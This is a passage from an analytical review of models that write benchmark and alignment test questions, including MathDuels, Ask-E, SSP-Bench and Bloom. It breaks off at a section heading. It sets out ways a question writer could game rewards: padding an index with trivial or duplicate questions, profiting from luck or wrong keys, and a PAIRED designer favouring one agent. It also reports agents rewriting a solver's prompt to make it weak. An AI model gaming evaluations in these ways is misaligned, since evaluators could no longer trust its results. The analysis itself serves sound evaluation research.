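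*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison with a similar result, though it measures something different. It had 19 models write 30 mathematics problems each and solve the problems the others wrote. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, which other models solved 62.9% of the time. The models generally struggled to write hard problems, and about 39% of the valid ones were solved by every model that attempted them.

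MathDuels rates writers by the average difficulty of their problems. It estimates difficulty with the Rasch model, a version of item response theory that gives every item the same discrimination. A writer therefore gets no credit for problems that separate models more sharply. To discourage wrong answer keys, MathDuels removes invalid problems and limits the credit for problems whose author had the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 decided which problems were valid and which answers were right whenever a solver disagreed with the key. GPT-5.4 was also a contestant, so its rulings may have favoured its own answers.

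In some smaller studies, strong solvers wrote easy questions. For example, *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a programming contest among eight models in which o3-mini solved problems well but set some of the easiest ones. However, each model wrote only five programming problems.

Newer models have had similar trouble when asked to build entire benchmarks. Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*, an informal 2026 project that happens to share the name, asked models for practical tests that other leading models would fail. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded, while the others mostly produced tests that were too easy or impossible. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, asked AI agents to build tests on which the strongest model would score between 40% and 60% and lead the weakest by at least 20 points. The strongest model scored above 60% on 30 of the 32 tests, and 20 tests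 missed the required gap.

A model's ability to answer questions therefore seems to differ somewhat from its ability to write them, but most of this evidence concerns whether a model can write hard questions. BenchBench directly measures how well the questions separate models, but it tests too few question-writing models to be conclusive.

### Different subjects, different best writers

The best writer also depends on the subject and language. Qwen3-Next came last in the overall table but had the highest discrimination in Chinese computer science (0.434). Llama 4 Maverick came last in Chinese computer science, with a discrimination of 0.270 and 23.9% of its questions broken, but second of eight in English computer science, with a discrimination of 0.298 and 6.4% broken.

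Across the six writers that took part in both languages, the rank correlation between the two orderings is only 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick accounts for nearly all the disagreement. The other five finished in the same order, except that gpt-5-mini and Qwen3-Next swapped the top two places.

### Own-family effects

A model may have an advantage on questions that it or a related model wrote. Zheng and colleagues compared each model family's accuracy on its own English-language computer science questions with its accuracy on those written by other families. Six of the eight families did better on their own questions, but by at most 2.6 percentage points (GPT). Qwen did 3.1 points worse on its own questions, and Claude did 9.1 points worse.

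A family that writes harder questions will look worse by this measure. Qwen's questions were about 4 points harder than the others for the whole panel, which more than accounts for its gap. Claude's were about 3 points harder, which leaves its result unexplained. That result comes from one Claude model and 243 questions, so some of the gap may be chance.

Other studies found larger effects. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) divided each model's accuracy by the panel's average, both on a test it had written and on a human-written one. The ratio was higher on the model's own test, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

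Most of this advantage came from wrong answer keys. When the researchers kept the human-written questions but used a model's own answers as the key, its advantage was still 0.092 in mathematics and 0.055 in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test. BenchBench's filter may have kept family effects small by removing many wrong keys.

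Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having several models check each other's answer keys, reword each other's questions and pool their tests. This raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833 across their experiments.

The problem can be worse when models also grade the answers. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation tests that models both wrote and graded, and found enough bias that each model ranked itself first. In Guo and colleagues' study, where the models being tested graded each other, OpenAI models gave other OpenAI models an average of 79.9 points out of 100 and non-OpenAI models 70.9. Some of that gap may be because the OpenAI models gave better answers.

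### Weak agreement in the human audit

BenchBench's broken rate depends heavily on the judge model, so Zheng and colleagues asked two people to check 150 questions, 25 from each of the six writers. On the 146 questions with complete ratings, the raters agreed 97.3% of the time about whether a question had a fatal flaw. Almost all of that agreement was on questions that neither rater flagged. Between them they flagged five questions, but they agreed on only one of those.

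Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 for fatal flaws. It was 0.02 for whether the key was correct and −0.88 for ambiguity, which suggests that the raters used the scale differently. α can be low when nearly every question gets the same rating, so the raters were not necessarily careless.

The audit still can't confirm that the filter removes the right questions. Writers with higher broken rates tended to have more fatal flaws (rank correlation 0.46), but the interval runs from −0.57 to 1.00.

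### The composite index as a reward

Zheng and colleagues combine three of their measures into a Design Quality Index:

index = z(discrimination) − z(broken rate) − z(negative rate)

The negative rate is the share of questions with negative discrimination. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value lies from the group's mean, which puts the three measures on a common scale. Among the six writers, one standard deviation is 0.037 for discrimination, 3.9 percentage points for the broken rate and 1.7 percentage points for the negative rate.

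The researchers use the index to describe writers, not to train them. It would be a better reward than difficulty alone, because it penalises faulty questions and depends on which models succeed. But a writer could still raise its index without writing a better test.

One way is to include trivial questions. Suppose Qwen3-Next replaced half of its questions with ones that every model solves, and that these were never broken and counted as having zero discrimination. Its mean discrimination, broken rate and negative rate would all halve. With the group's means and standard deviations held fixed, the first change would lower its index by 2.6 units, and the other two would raise it by 1.8 and 3.7 units. The index would rise from −4.2 to −1.3, even though half of the questions could not separate models.

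gpt-5-mini would lose about 1.6 units by doing the same, because it has more discrimination to lose and fewer faults to dilute. If questions that everyone solves were left out of the discrimination average, every writer would gain. Quotas for hard questions would not prevent this, because the writer could label a trivial question as hard.

A question writer can also cheat by submitting near-duplicates. Models tend to get such questions right or wrong together, so if the rest score comes from the same writer's questions, each copy raises the item-rest correlation of the others. The index would go up even though the copies add little information. Topic quotas limit this but still allow many similar questions within a topic.

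A writer's questions could also separate models on the wrong skill, because the index doesn't measure validity. For example, BenchBench requires some answers to be lists in a strict computer format, and weaker models may often get the format wrong even if they know the subject.

Because z-scores compare writers with each other, a writer's index also rises when the others get worse. If all the writers improved equally, none of their scores would change. The index rates a whole set of questions together, so as a training reward it would not show which questions had helped.

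## Ask-E: rewarding a question that exactly one of two models can solve

*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing and training question writers. Unlike BenchBench's index, Ask-E scores each question separately. A model writes a mathematics question for two other models, and the question counts as a success if exactly one of them solves it.

Pratt and colleagues use two solvers because a reward based on only one is too easy to earn. If the reward is for questions the solver gets right, the writer can produce "What is 1 + 1?" If it is for questions the solver gets wrong, the writer can produce "Guess the number I picked between one and a million." Neither question takes mathematical skill to write. Pratt and colleagues argue that to write a question only one of two solvers gets right, the writer has to estimate how hard the question is, which requires understanding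 how to solve it.

### How a session works

The writer first gets four rounds to probe how the two solvers differ. In each round, it gives both solvers a question, then receives each solver's answer and a short summary of its reasoning. The solvers receive only the current question and nothing from earlier rounds.

The writer then submits its final question. Both solvers answer it, and so does a third model, the cross-check solver, whose answer serves as the key. In the benchmark, the cross-check solver is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answers the question three times. If its three answers disagree, the question fails, which happened in at most 1% of any writer's sessions. Otherwise, the question succeeds if exactly one of the two solvers matches the key.

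In one session, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote questions for a Ministral model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion.

| Round | Question | Ministral (3B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remainder when 2023²⁰²³ is divided by 100 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | Tenth term of a sequence defined by a recurrence | 4181 | 4181 |
| 3 | Number of 8-letter strings of A, B and C that never contain AB | 1393 | 2584 |
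| 4 | Expected rolls of a die to get two sixes in a row | 42 | 42 |
| Final | Number of 6-letter strings of A, B, C and D that never contain AB | 2397 | 2911 |

The third round exposed a weakness in the smaller model, and the writer returned to it in the final question. To solve that question, let Sₙ be the number of valid strings of length n. Any of the four letters can follow a valid string, except that B can't follow A. The valid strings of length n − 1 that end in A are just the valid strings of length n − 2 with an A added, so

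Sₙ = 4Sₙ₋₁ − Sₙ₋₂

Starting from S₀ = 1 and S₁ = 4, this gives 15, 56, 209, 780 and finally 2911.

This is a good question because its wording is clear, its answer is easy to verify, and a solver has to set up the counting correctly to get it right. The writer also had some evidence that it would work, but each solver answered only once, and the final question is close to a copy of the third. If the writer did this in all ten sessions with the same pair, the ten questions would add little more information than one.

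### The benchmark

The benchmark's 20 solvers are 17 open-weight models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and three Gemini Flash models. They form 190 pairs, and each writer faces every pair ten times, for 1,900 sessions per writer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 44.9% of its sessions, Qwen3.5-27B in 37.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 37.2%, Qwen3.5-4B in 27.2% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 25.2%. The weaker writers mostly failed because both solvers could answer their questions. Pratt and colleagues conclude that more capable models write better questions, but five writers are too few to show this convincingly. The five also don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

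Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when one solver was small and the other large, since many questions are too hard for the small one but not for the large one. It did less well with two small solvers, and worst with two strong ones, where the gap in ability is narrow and the question also has to be hard. But ranking the leading models requires questions that separate two strong solvers.

The benchmark's answer keys seem sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both a writer and the cross-check solver, so the researchers regraded every session with Claude Opus 5. No writer's success rate changed by more than 0.6 percentage points.

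It is less clear how much the writers adapt to each pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 questions without probing, and the researchers tried each one on all 190 pairs. The success rate was 16.3%. Both solvers were right in 81.7% of cases, about what would happen if 18 of the 20 solvers could answer every question. The researchers take the gap between 16.3% and 44.9% as evidence that the writer adjusts its questions to the pair.

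But a writer could beat 44.9% by giving every pair the same question. If ten of the solvers reliably solved it and the other ten reliably failed, it would divide 10 × 10 = 100 of the 190 pairs, or 53%. Probing might therefore have helped partly by showing the writer that its questions were too easy in general. There is some evidence of adaptation from a separate test, in which the better writers' questions for a pair of Gemini models were substantially harder for an independent solver than their questions for a pair of small models, while the weaker writers' questions hardly differed.

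### Training with the writer's own answers as the key

Pratt and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B to write questions, in three separate runs of 200 steps. They used 12 small solvers that were no better at mathematics than the writer, so that it couldn't improve by learning from a stronger model. The writer earned +1.0 if exactly one of two solvers was correct, +0.2 if both were, and −0.2 if neither was. The researchers found that rewarding easy questions more than hard ones helped, possibly because both solvers tend to fail on unclear questions.

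Ask-E also gives a bonus for diversity, based on how much a question differs from the five most similar of the latest 5,000. It multiplies this bonus by the main reward, or by zero if the main reward is negative, so the writer gets no bonus for a question that is novel but nonsensical. The paper says only successful questions get the bonus, but by its formula a question that both solvers answer correctly would still get a fifth of it.

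This scheme handles most wrong answer keys much better than a reward for questions that models fail. If the key is wrong, usually neither solver will match it, and the writer loses 0.2 instead of getting the full reward. The exception is when one solver gives the same wrong answer as the key.

That exception matters more in training than in the benchmark, because in training the answer key comes from the writer. A copy of the writer with its current weights answers the final question once, without the benchmark's requirement that three answers agree. The researchers took the key from the writer so that no information from a stronger model could reach it through the reward.

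They argue that the answer key doesn't have to be correct. A teacher could set an exam question without working out the answer, then see whether part of the class gives the same answer while the rest give various others. They say that writing a question that produces this pattern takes essentially the same skill as writing one with a known answer.

This works only if the students who agree are usually right, but models often agree on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. Agreement is higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Open-ended mathematics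 questions have many more possible wrong answers, so models agree by coincidence less often, but two models that make the same mistake will still get the same number.

One of the 12 training solvers is Qwen3.5-4B, the model the writer started from, and it appears in 11 of the 66 possible pairs. In those pairs, this solver is likely to match the key even when the key is wrong, so the writer can earn the full reward if the other solver answers correctly and is marked wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that models tend to repeat their own mistakes when they take a test they wrote, which suggests that this could happen fairly often on hard questions.

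The success rate rose in all three runs. But the writer's own answers determined what counted as success, so some of the rise could come from questions with wrong answer keys. Regrading the trained writer's questions with a stronger model would show whether it did, but the paper reports such a check only for the benchmark.

### Small gains in mathematics

The researchers also tested whether learning to write questions made the model better at answering them. The model answered each problem in four mathematics tests eight times, before and after training. The figures after training are averages of the three runs.

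| Test | Problems | Average score, before → after | At least one of eight correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.1% → 67.4% | 87.8% → 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.2% → 57.2% | 83.3% → 83.3% |
| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.0% → 46.0% | 70.0% → 72.2% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.9% → 44.9% | 70.3% → 71.3% |

The average score across all 550 problems rose by 1.1 percentage points, with gains of between 0.7 and 1.4 in individual runs. Pratt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the gain is real. However, all three gains are calculated from the same measurement of the original model. If that score was half a point too low by chance, all three gains are half a point too high.

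Even if the gain is real, the model may have learned to write shorter answers rather than to understand mathematics better. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model to answer questions that another system had written. On their harder test questions, about 55% of the answers that changed from wrong to right were ones that the original model had run out of space to finish. Ask-E's mathematics tests also count most unfinished answers as wrong, and its training limits the length of the writer's replies. However, Ask-E ran the model without extended reasoning, which would make unfinished answers less common.

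### Paying for luck

It doesn't matter to Ask-E which of the two solvers is right. Suppose the weaker solver has a chance w of solving a question, the stronger has a chance s, and their results are independent. The chance that exactly one of them succeeds is

s(1 − w) + w(1 − s)

We could instead pay +1 when only the stronger solver succeeds and −1 when only the weaker does. The average payment is then

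s(1 − w) − w(1 − s) = s − w

which is the stronger solver's success rate minus the weaker's. The table compares this ordered rule with Ask-E's unordered one.

| Weaker solver succeeds | Stronger solver succeeds | Unordered payment | Ordered payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.68 | −0.60 |

The unordered rule gives an average reward of 0.50 to a question that both solvers get right half the time, although this question doesn't separate them. A hard question that the stronger solver sometimes gets right and the weaker never does receives 0.40. Ask-E's penalty when neither solver is correct widens this gap. It lowers the hard question's average reward to 0.28 but leaves the other question's at 0.50, because there the +0.2 for two correct answers cancels out the penalty.

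Averaged over all pairs of models in a panel, the unordered reward is another measure of spread. If a share p of n models solves an item, exactly one model solves it in a share 2p(1 − p) × n/(n − 1) of the pairs. For each of items A, B and C from the eight-model example, this happens in 16 of the 28 pairs, so each would get a reward of 0.57. The ordered reward, like the item-rest correlation, depends on which models succeed. It would be +0.57 for A, which the four strongest models solve, 0 for B, and −0.57 for C, which only the four weakest solve.

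Pratt and colleagues acknowledge that a writer could exploit luck, for example by asking the solvers to flip a coin. The benchmark makes this less effective by requiring three cross-check answers to agree, but training has no such check. If all the models answered heads or tails at random, the three answers would agree a quarter of the time, and exactly one solver would then match them half the time. The writer would therefore succeed 12.5% of the time, compared with 50% without the check.

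The check also can't catch every ambiguous question. In the carriage-ride question from Land and Bikel's audit, the answer was $75 or $105, depending on how you read "twice the cost". If the cross-check solver always answered $75 while one of the other solvers answered $105, the question would count as a success. The researchers say they have seen no degenerate questions in practice.

### Why Ask-E ignores the order

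Ask-E rewards a question that exactly one model solves, whichever model that is. Rewarding only questions that the stronger model solves would require a trusted outside ranking of the models, and Ask-E is meant to work without that kind of supervision. The researchers also point out that a model that is weaker overall can be better at a particular question, especially when the two models are close in ability.

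When only one solver answered correctly, it was usually the stronger one. Only the weaker solver answered correctly on 75 (8.8%) of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 853 successful questions. In pairs with one solver below 4 billion parameters and one above 8 billion, this happened on 9 of 288 questions (3.1%).

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the researchers defined the weaker solver as the one with fewer correct answers on the same ten questions. Questions that both solve or both fail don't change the difference between their totals, so the "weaker" solver is always the one that solved fewer of the successful questions, and its share can't be more than half. If a coin flip decided which solver got each successful question right, the weaker solver's expected share would be about 31% for a pair with five successes. The observed 8.8% is well below that, so most of the questions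 probably did reflect a consistent difference between the solvers.

However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had not been trained on Ask-E's reward. Training gives a writer more incentive to find questions that earn the reward by luck, and the paper doesn't report how often the weaker solver was right on the trained writer's questions.

The researchers' reasons justify ignoring which solver does better, but not rewarding differences that arise by chance. We could have each solver answer ten times and reward the absolute difference between their success rates. A question that both solve half the time would then get an average reward of about 0.18 instead of 0.50, while a question with success rates of 20% and 80% would get about 0.60. This would take ten times as many answers, but it still wouldn't require ranking the solvers.

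The reward would still go to questions that weaker models reliably answer better than stronger ones. These questions help show how two models differ. But if we rank models by adding up their correct answers, such questions push the ranking in the wrong direction, unless the original ranking was wrong.

### Rewards that set the order in advance

An ordered reward can take its order from the agents' roles instead of a leaderboard. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, in which one AI agent designs tasks for two others, a protagonist and an antagonist. The designer's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The antagonist trains to increase this difference, which makes it the agent expected to score higher. An impossible task earns the designer nothing because both agents fail it.

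The antagonist also limits what the designer can teach. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that if the antagonist stops improving, the designer can't keep training the protagonist. A question writer with a fixed pair of solvers has a similar limit, since it earns nothing for questions too hard for the stronger solver.

A designer can also cheat by treating the two agents differently. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this seems to have happened when PAIRED's developers tested PAIRED on simulated robots. The designer could change the resistance of a robot's joints as it moved. It applied stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap without creating a useful task. The developers never fully worked out how the designer distinguished the two agents. Ask-E avoids the simplest version of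 this problem by sending both solvers the same text.

Another way to set the order is to give one solver extra help. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes small interactive tasks as computer programs, along with a hint for each, and then attempts them with and without the hint. Part of the writer's reward is its average score with the hint minus its average without it, measured over 16 attempts each. The model should do better with the hint, so the system doesn't need a ranking of different models. But the writer could widen the gap by moving necessary information from the task into the hint, and the gap would then reflect access to that information rather than capability.

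This difference also makes up only 40% of the writer's reward. The other 60% is for tasks that the model completes 40% to 60% of the time without the hint. A task that it completes half the time by luck would earn 0.6 out of 1, even if the hint made no difference. The mixed reward still produced useful training tasks. After training, the largest model's average score across eight tests was 8.1 points higher than before, and 5.3 points higher than with the best fixed set of tasks.

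Kulikov and colleagues use two models of very different sizes, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters, so there is little doubt which is stronger. Another model writes questions about computer science papers and revises them until the large model scores at least 0.65, the small one scores below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.20. The large and small models each attempt every question three times. With ordinary prompting the average gap was only 0.02, and after an average of 6.6 rounds of revision it was 0.31. Some of that gap is due to chance, because the system keeps a question only if the gap is large enough on those three attempts.

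The researchers also had a model repeatedly rewrite the system's instructions, which raised the share of questions that separated the two solvers from 62.1% to 79.6%. One change required questions that can't be answered without reading the paper. This probably makes the questions harder for the small model, but some questions depended too much on specific experimental numbers instead of testing reasoning that applies elsewhere. A question writer should have no control over how the solvers are run, but some agents cheated by rewriting the small model's prompt to tell it to be weak. The researchers partly fixed this by restricting what the agents could do.

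Questions with a smaller gap between solvers' scores can be better for training. When Kulikov and colleagues generated legal questions by ordinary prompting, the gap was 0.56, but the small model often scored zero on every attempt, which left it little to learn from. They then had a judge model choose which questions to keep, based partly on how much the small model's scores varied. The gap fell to 0.42, but the small model scored 0.44 on a separate legal test after training on these questions, compared with 0.38 after training on the original ones.

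## SSP-Bench and Bloom: questions meant to separate levels of alignment

Ask-E doesn't need a ranking of its solvers because a mathematics question has one right answer, which a third model can usually find. Questions about alignment often have no agreed answer. For example, two people who labelled a sample of prompts for *SSP-Bench*, a recent set of alignment tests, disagreed about whether a request for a phishing email to use in security training was borderline or clearly unsafe.

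Models are also harder to rank by alignment. Alignment covers several traits, such as refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and not making things up, and one model can do better than another on some of these and worse on others. A more capable model isn't necessarily better behaved, as Amber-6.7B's results on TruthfulQA showed, so we can't use general ability to judge whether an alignment question separates models in the right direction.

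Anthropic published a large collection of model-written tests of behaviour in 2022. SSP-Bench and Anthropic's Bloom are more recent attempts to have models write alignment tests, and their developers checked more carefully whether the questions separate models.

### How SSP-Bench builds its questions

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates fresh questions about four traits. It avoids fixed tests because most models now score close to 100% on them and some may have seen them in training.

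| Trait | What a model should do | Outside source | Who or what scores the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | refuse a harmful request or respond safely | reports of real AI incidents, older attack prompts | a judge model |
| Over-refusal | answer a harmless question that sounds risky | Wikipedia, older harmless prompts | a judge model |
| Hallucination | answer correctly or admit not knowing | Wikipedia | a judge model with the Wikipedia answer |
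| Privacy | withhold personal details | legal and medical texts with invented details | a program that searches for those details |

The outside sources are meant to keep the answer key independent of the models being tested. This works best for hallucination and privacy, where the source contains the relevant fact or personal detail. For safety and over-refusal, the source supplies only the topic. A language model writes a prompt that a well-aligned model is supposed to refuse (for safety) or answer (for over-refusal), and another model judges the response.

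Human checks suggest that most of these prompts are sound. Two people each labelled 200 safety prompts as safe, unsafe or borderline, and agreed on 93.5%. But the answer key is doubtful for some items. One safety prompt asks for a comedian's gentle jokes about wedding traditions, which few people would want a model to refuse. A common type of privacy item asks a model to rewrite a patient's record in its own words, and the model fails if it repeats the targeted details. The user already has the record, so whether repeating them is a leak is debatable. On average, the models failed 93.9% of these items.

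Questions for three of the traits come from a loop with eight rounds, while privacy questions come from fixed templates. In each round, a model writes questions, automatic checks remove unsuitable ones, and a steering panel of three small models (2 to 3 billion parameters) answers the rest. The panel's results show the question writer which topics are too easy or too hard.

A second panel, the selection panel, then answers all the surviving questions, and its results determine which ones go into the test. It contains older Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of many sizes. The final rankings come from a testing panel of 24 models that took no part in the selection. This improves on choosing and testing with the same panel, as *ActuBench* did, because a question may separate the selection models by chance, and those results don't count toward the final rankings. The panels are still partly related,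 since half of the 24 tested models are newer Qwen, Llama or Gemma models.

Deniz and colleagues also repeated the generation with a much stronger steering panel. The safety questions from the two versions ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so the choice of steering panel seems to matter little. They did not repeat the experiment with a different selection panel.

### The selection score

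SSP-Bench selects questions by a weighted sum of four measures, similar to AutoBencher's but applied to individual questions instead of topics:

- difficulty, 1 − p, the share of the selection panel that fails
- separability, which is the same as spread, p(1 − p)
- novelty, how far a question's meaning is from questions in the older tests
- diversity, how far apart the selected questions are from each other

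Separability has a weight of 5, the highest of the four, but the other weights are unpublished. If difficulty had a weight of 1, the first two measures would add up to

(1 − p) + 5p(1 − p)

This peaks at 1.8, when 40% of the panel succeeds. A question that every model fails would get 1.0, and one that every model passes would get 0. The formula therefore favours questions that divide the panel, with a slight preference for hard ones.

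Deniz and colleagues justify separability as the core of Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), but they leave out a², which reflects how sharply a question separates models. Their p also averages over a panel of very different models, whereas P is the chance of success at one level of ability. They give the example of a prompt that strong models refuse and weaker ones answer unsafely, but a prompt that weaker models refuse and strong ones answer unsafely would get the same score.

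The researchers compared their selection method with simpler ones. Their quality score combines how consistently three independently generated tests rank the models with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than one percentage point. On safety, the score was 0.896 for random selection, 0.947 for choosing the hardest questions and 0.954 for the full formula. The last two differ by 0.007, which is less than the 0.009 by which random selections typically varied.

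Choosing hard questions probably works well here because most models pass most safety prompts, with an average success rate of about 85% in the testing panel. When the success rate p is well above one half, a harder question usually has a larger spread too, so choosing by difficulty or by spread gives many of the same questions. This would not hold for prompts that most models fail.

A high quality score also doesn't mean that a test measures alignment. A test that consistently ranked models by answer length could score just as well. The threshold of one percentage point is also low, because two equally good models with success rates near 90% would often differ by that much by chance on the 1,281 hallucination questions. With a threshold of three points, the share of separated pairs falls from 86% to 62% for hallucination and from 94% to 83% for safety.

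### Mixed traits in a safety score

Deniz and colleagues compared their fresh safety ranking with the one from aiXamine, an older collection of fixed tests that they helped develop. The two rankings hardly agreed, with a Kendall's τ of −0.016 (95% interval −0.394 to 0.360). Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs.

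aiXamine's safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two use automatic moderation tools to check the model's output for harmful language. When the researchers used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670 (0.478 to 0.841), which means that the two rankings agreed on about five pairs out of six.

Deniz and colleagues call this problem construct mixing. The fresh questions measure refusal, so their scores agree with scores on older refusal tests but not with an average that also includes tests of something else. The fresh scores also correlated negatively with both moderation tests, though neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

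Two tests out of nine can have this much influence because their scores vary more. Qwen3.5 models scored about 42% on one of the moderation tests. Compared with a score of 100%, that lowers a nine-test average by 6.4 points, and aiXamine safety scores span only 14.1 points. The researchers suggest that Qwen3.5 models score badly because they refuse so often that the tools have little text to assess. That doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a short refusal contains no harmful language and should pass.

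The near-zero agreement also depends heavily on which models take the tests, as item statistics do. The five Qwen3.5 models take the last five places in the older ranking but places three to seven in the fresh one. Recalculating τ from the published scores gives about −0.10 for all 24 models and about +0.26 without those five.

A comparison with HELM Safety, an independent set of tests, also supports a more cautious reading. It covers ten models, none from the Qwen family. For these ten, the fresh ranking's agreement with aiXamine's full average was 0.467. Its agreement with HELM's overall score was higher, at 0.600, but using only HELM's refusal tests lowered that to 0.511. With ten models, these differences could easily be chance, and they don't show that separating the traits always brings rankings closer together.

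HELM contains a clear example of mixed traits. One of its tests, XSTest, measures whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and its correlation with the fresh safety ranking was −0.511. Models that refuse more harmful prompts do better on the SSP-Bench safety test but tend to do worse on XSTest, so averaging the two scores hides how a model did on each.

The refusal questions may measure a general reluctance to answer, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. In SSP-Bench, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.836). The Qwen3.5 models responded safely to 98–99% of harmful prompts but answered only 79–84% of harmless ones. Gemini 3 Flash answered all the harmless prompts but responded safely to 55.5% of the harmful ones.

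If the reward depends only on refusals, a question writer could be rewarded for any question that separates cautious models from eager ones. Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic would help, because a model would have to tell them apart to pass both.

### Safety and size in the Gemma-3 family

The four Gemma-3 models in SSP-Bench come from the same developer and differ mainly in size, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows their success rates in per cent, with results from aiXamine in the first results column and from SSP-Bench in the others.

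| Model | Safety, older tests | Safety, fresh test | Harmless questions answered | No false answer to factual questions | Personal details withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 93.3 | 93.8 | 96.3 | 46.4 | 29.8 |
| 4B | 92.5 | 91.4 | 99.6 | 74.2 | 23.9 |
| 12B | 92.4 | 84.4 | 99.6 | 82.7 | 37.5 |
| 27B | 92.2 | 85.5 | 99.7 | 85.6 | 25.4 |

The larger models do much better on facts but worse on the fresh safety test, where success falls from 93.8% for the 1B model to 85.5% for the 27B model. Privacy results follow neither pattern. If we judged the safety prompts by whether the more capable models passed them, many would look reversed, like item C in the eight-model example.

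The 8.3-point fall is too large to be sampling error, since chance accounts for about two points either way with 1,768 safety prompts. In the responses the researchers read, the 27B model often began with a warning and then gave the harmful content in full.

The smaller model may seem better aligned only because it knows less. One of the paper's two examples asks how to word a post about an eating disorder so that moderators don't remove it. The 27B model explained specific techniques. The 1B model didn't refuse, but gave general advice about phrasing, which the judge accepted as safe. It may not have known how to evade moderation. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the 1B model can give equally detailed advice on harmless topics.

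The exact size of the fall is also uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In a separate comparison of two judge models, one judge rated only 13.5% of Gemma-3-27B's responses safe, but the same judge rated 85.5% safe elsewhere in the paper. The figures for GPT-4o (42.0% and 68.0%) and Llama 3.3 70B (26.3% and 51.7%) conflict too, and Deniz and colleagues don't explain why. The comparison leaves out the 1B model, so it doesn't show how much the fall would change.

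Scores also depend on the judge. In that comparison, the main judge rated 75% of responses safe on average, and the second judge, LlamaGuard 4, rated 96% safe. The two ranked the models similarly (τ = 0.865), so the choice of judge matters less for comparing models than for scoring questions. A prompt that splits the panel evenly under one judge might show almost no spread under the other.

### How Bloom tests a named behaviour

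SSP-Bench has no models whose true level of safety is known. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by deliberately making some models misbehave. Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that estimates how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher names.

One of the behaviours they tested is delusional sycophancy, which means encouraging a user's delusions instead of offering a reality check. Bloom works in four stages:

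1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, along with any example conversations, and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
2. It invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. In this case, a user might believe they can communicate with their pet by telepathy.
3. A model plays the user, and any software tools in the scenario, in a conversation with the model under test.
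4. A judge model scores the conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared.

The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it for 16 models and four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, sabotage under instructions, self-preservation and favouring one's own work. Claude Opus 4.1 did all the writing, acting and judging, and produced three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour.

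By default, the conversation adapts to the model's replies, so two models don't take exactly the same test. This makes it harder to say which part of an item separates them. In one experiment, four models each played the user in the same scenarios, which tested for "increasing pep", a tendency to become more cheerful as a conversation goes on. When GPT-5 played the user, a model with this tendency scored about 1 point higher than a normal one. With the other three, the gap was about 6 points. A small gap can therefore come from the model playing the user rather than from the scenario.

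The choice of model to write the scenarios also matters, because two models given the same description can end up testing somewhat different things. When asked to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost entirely neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model.

Gupta and colleagues also ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave consistent results, but those with middling averages varied a lot between runs. As with Ask-E, rewarding spread would therefore partly reward luck, unless researchers ran each scenario several times on each model.

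### Agreement with human labels

No answer key exists for these conversations, so the results depend on the judge. Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 conversations covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus 4.1 agreed with the human scores most consistently when the behaviour was clearly present or clearly absent.

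This is good agreement, but with 40 conversations the 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers chose conversations from across the range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. They had also refined the judge's instructions by looking at mistakes made by Claude models. The report doesn't include a measure of how well two people would have agreed, so we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge.

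### Comparing groups known to differ

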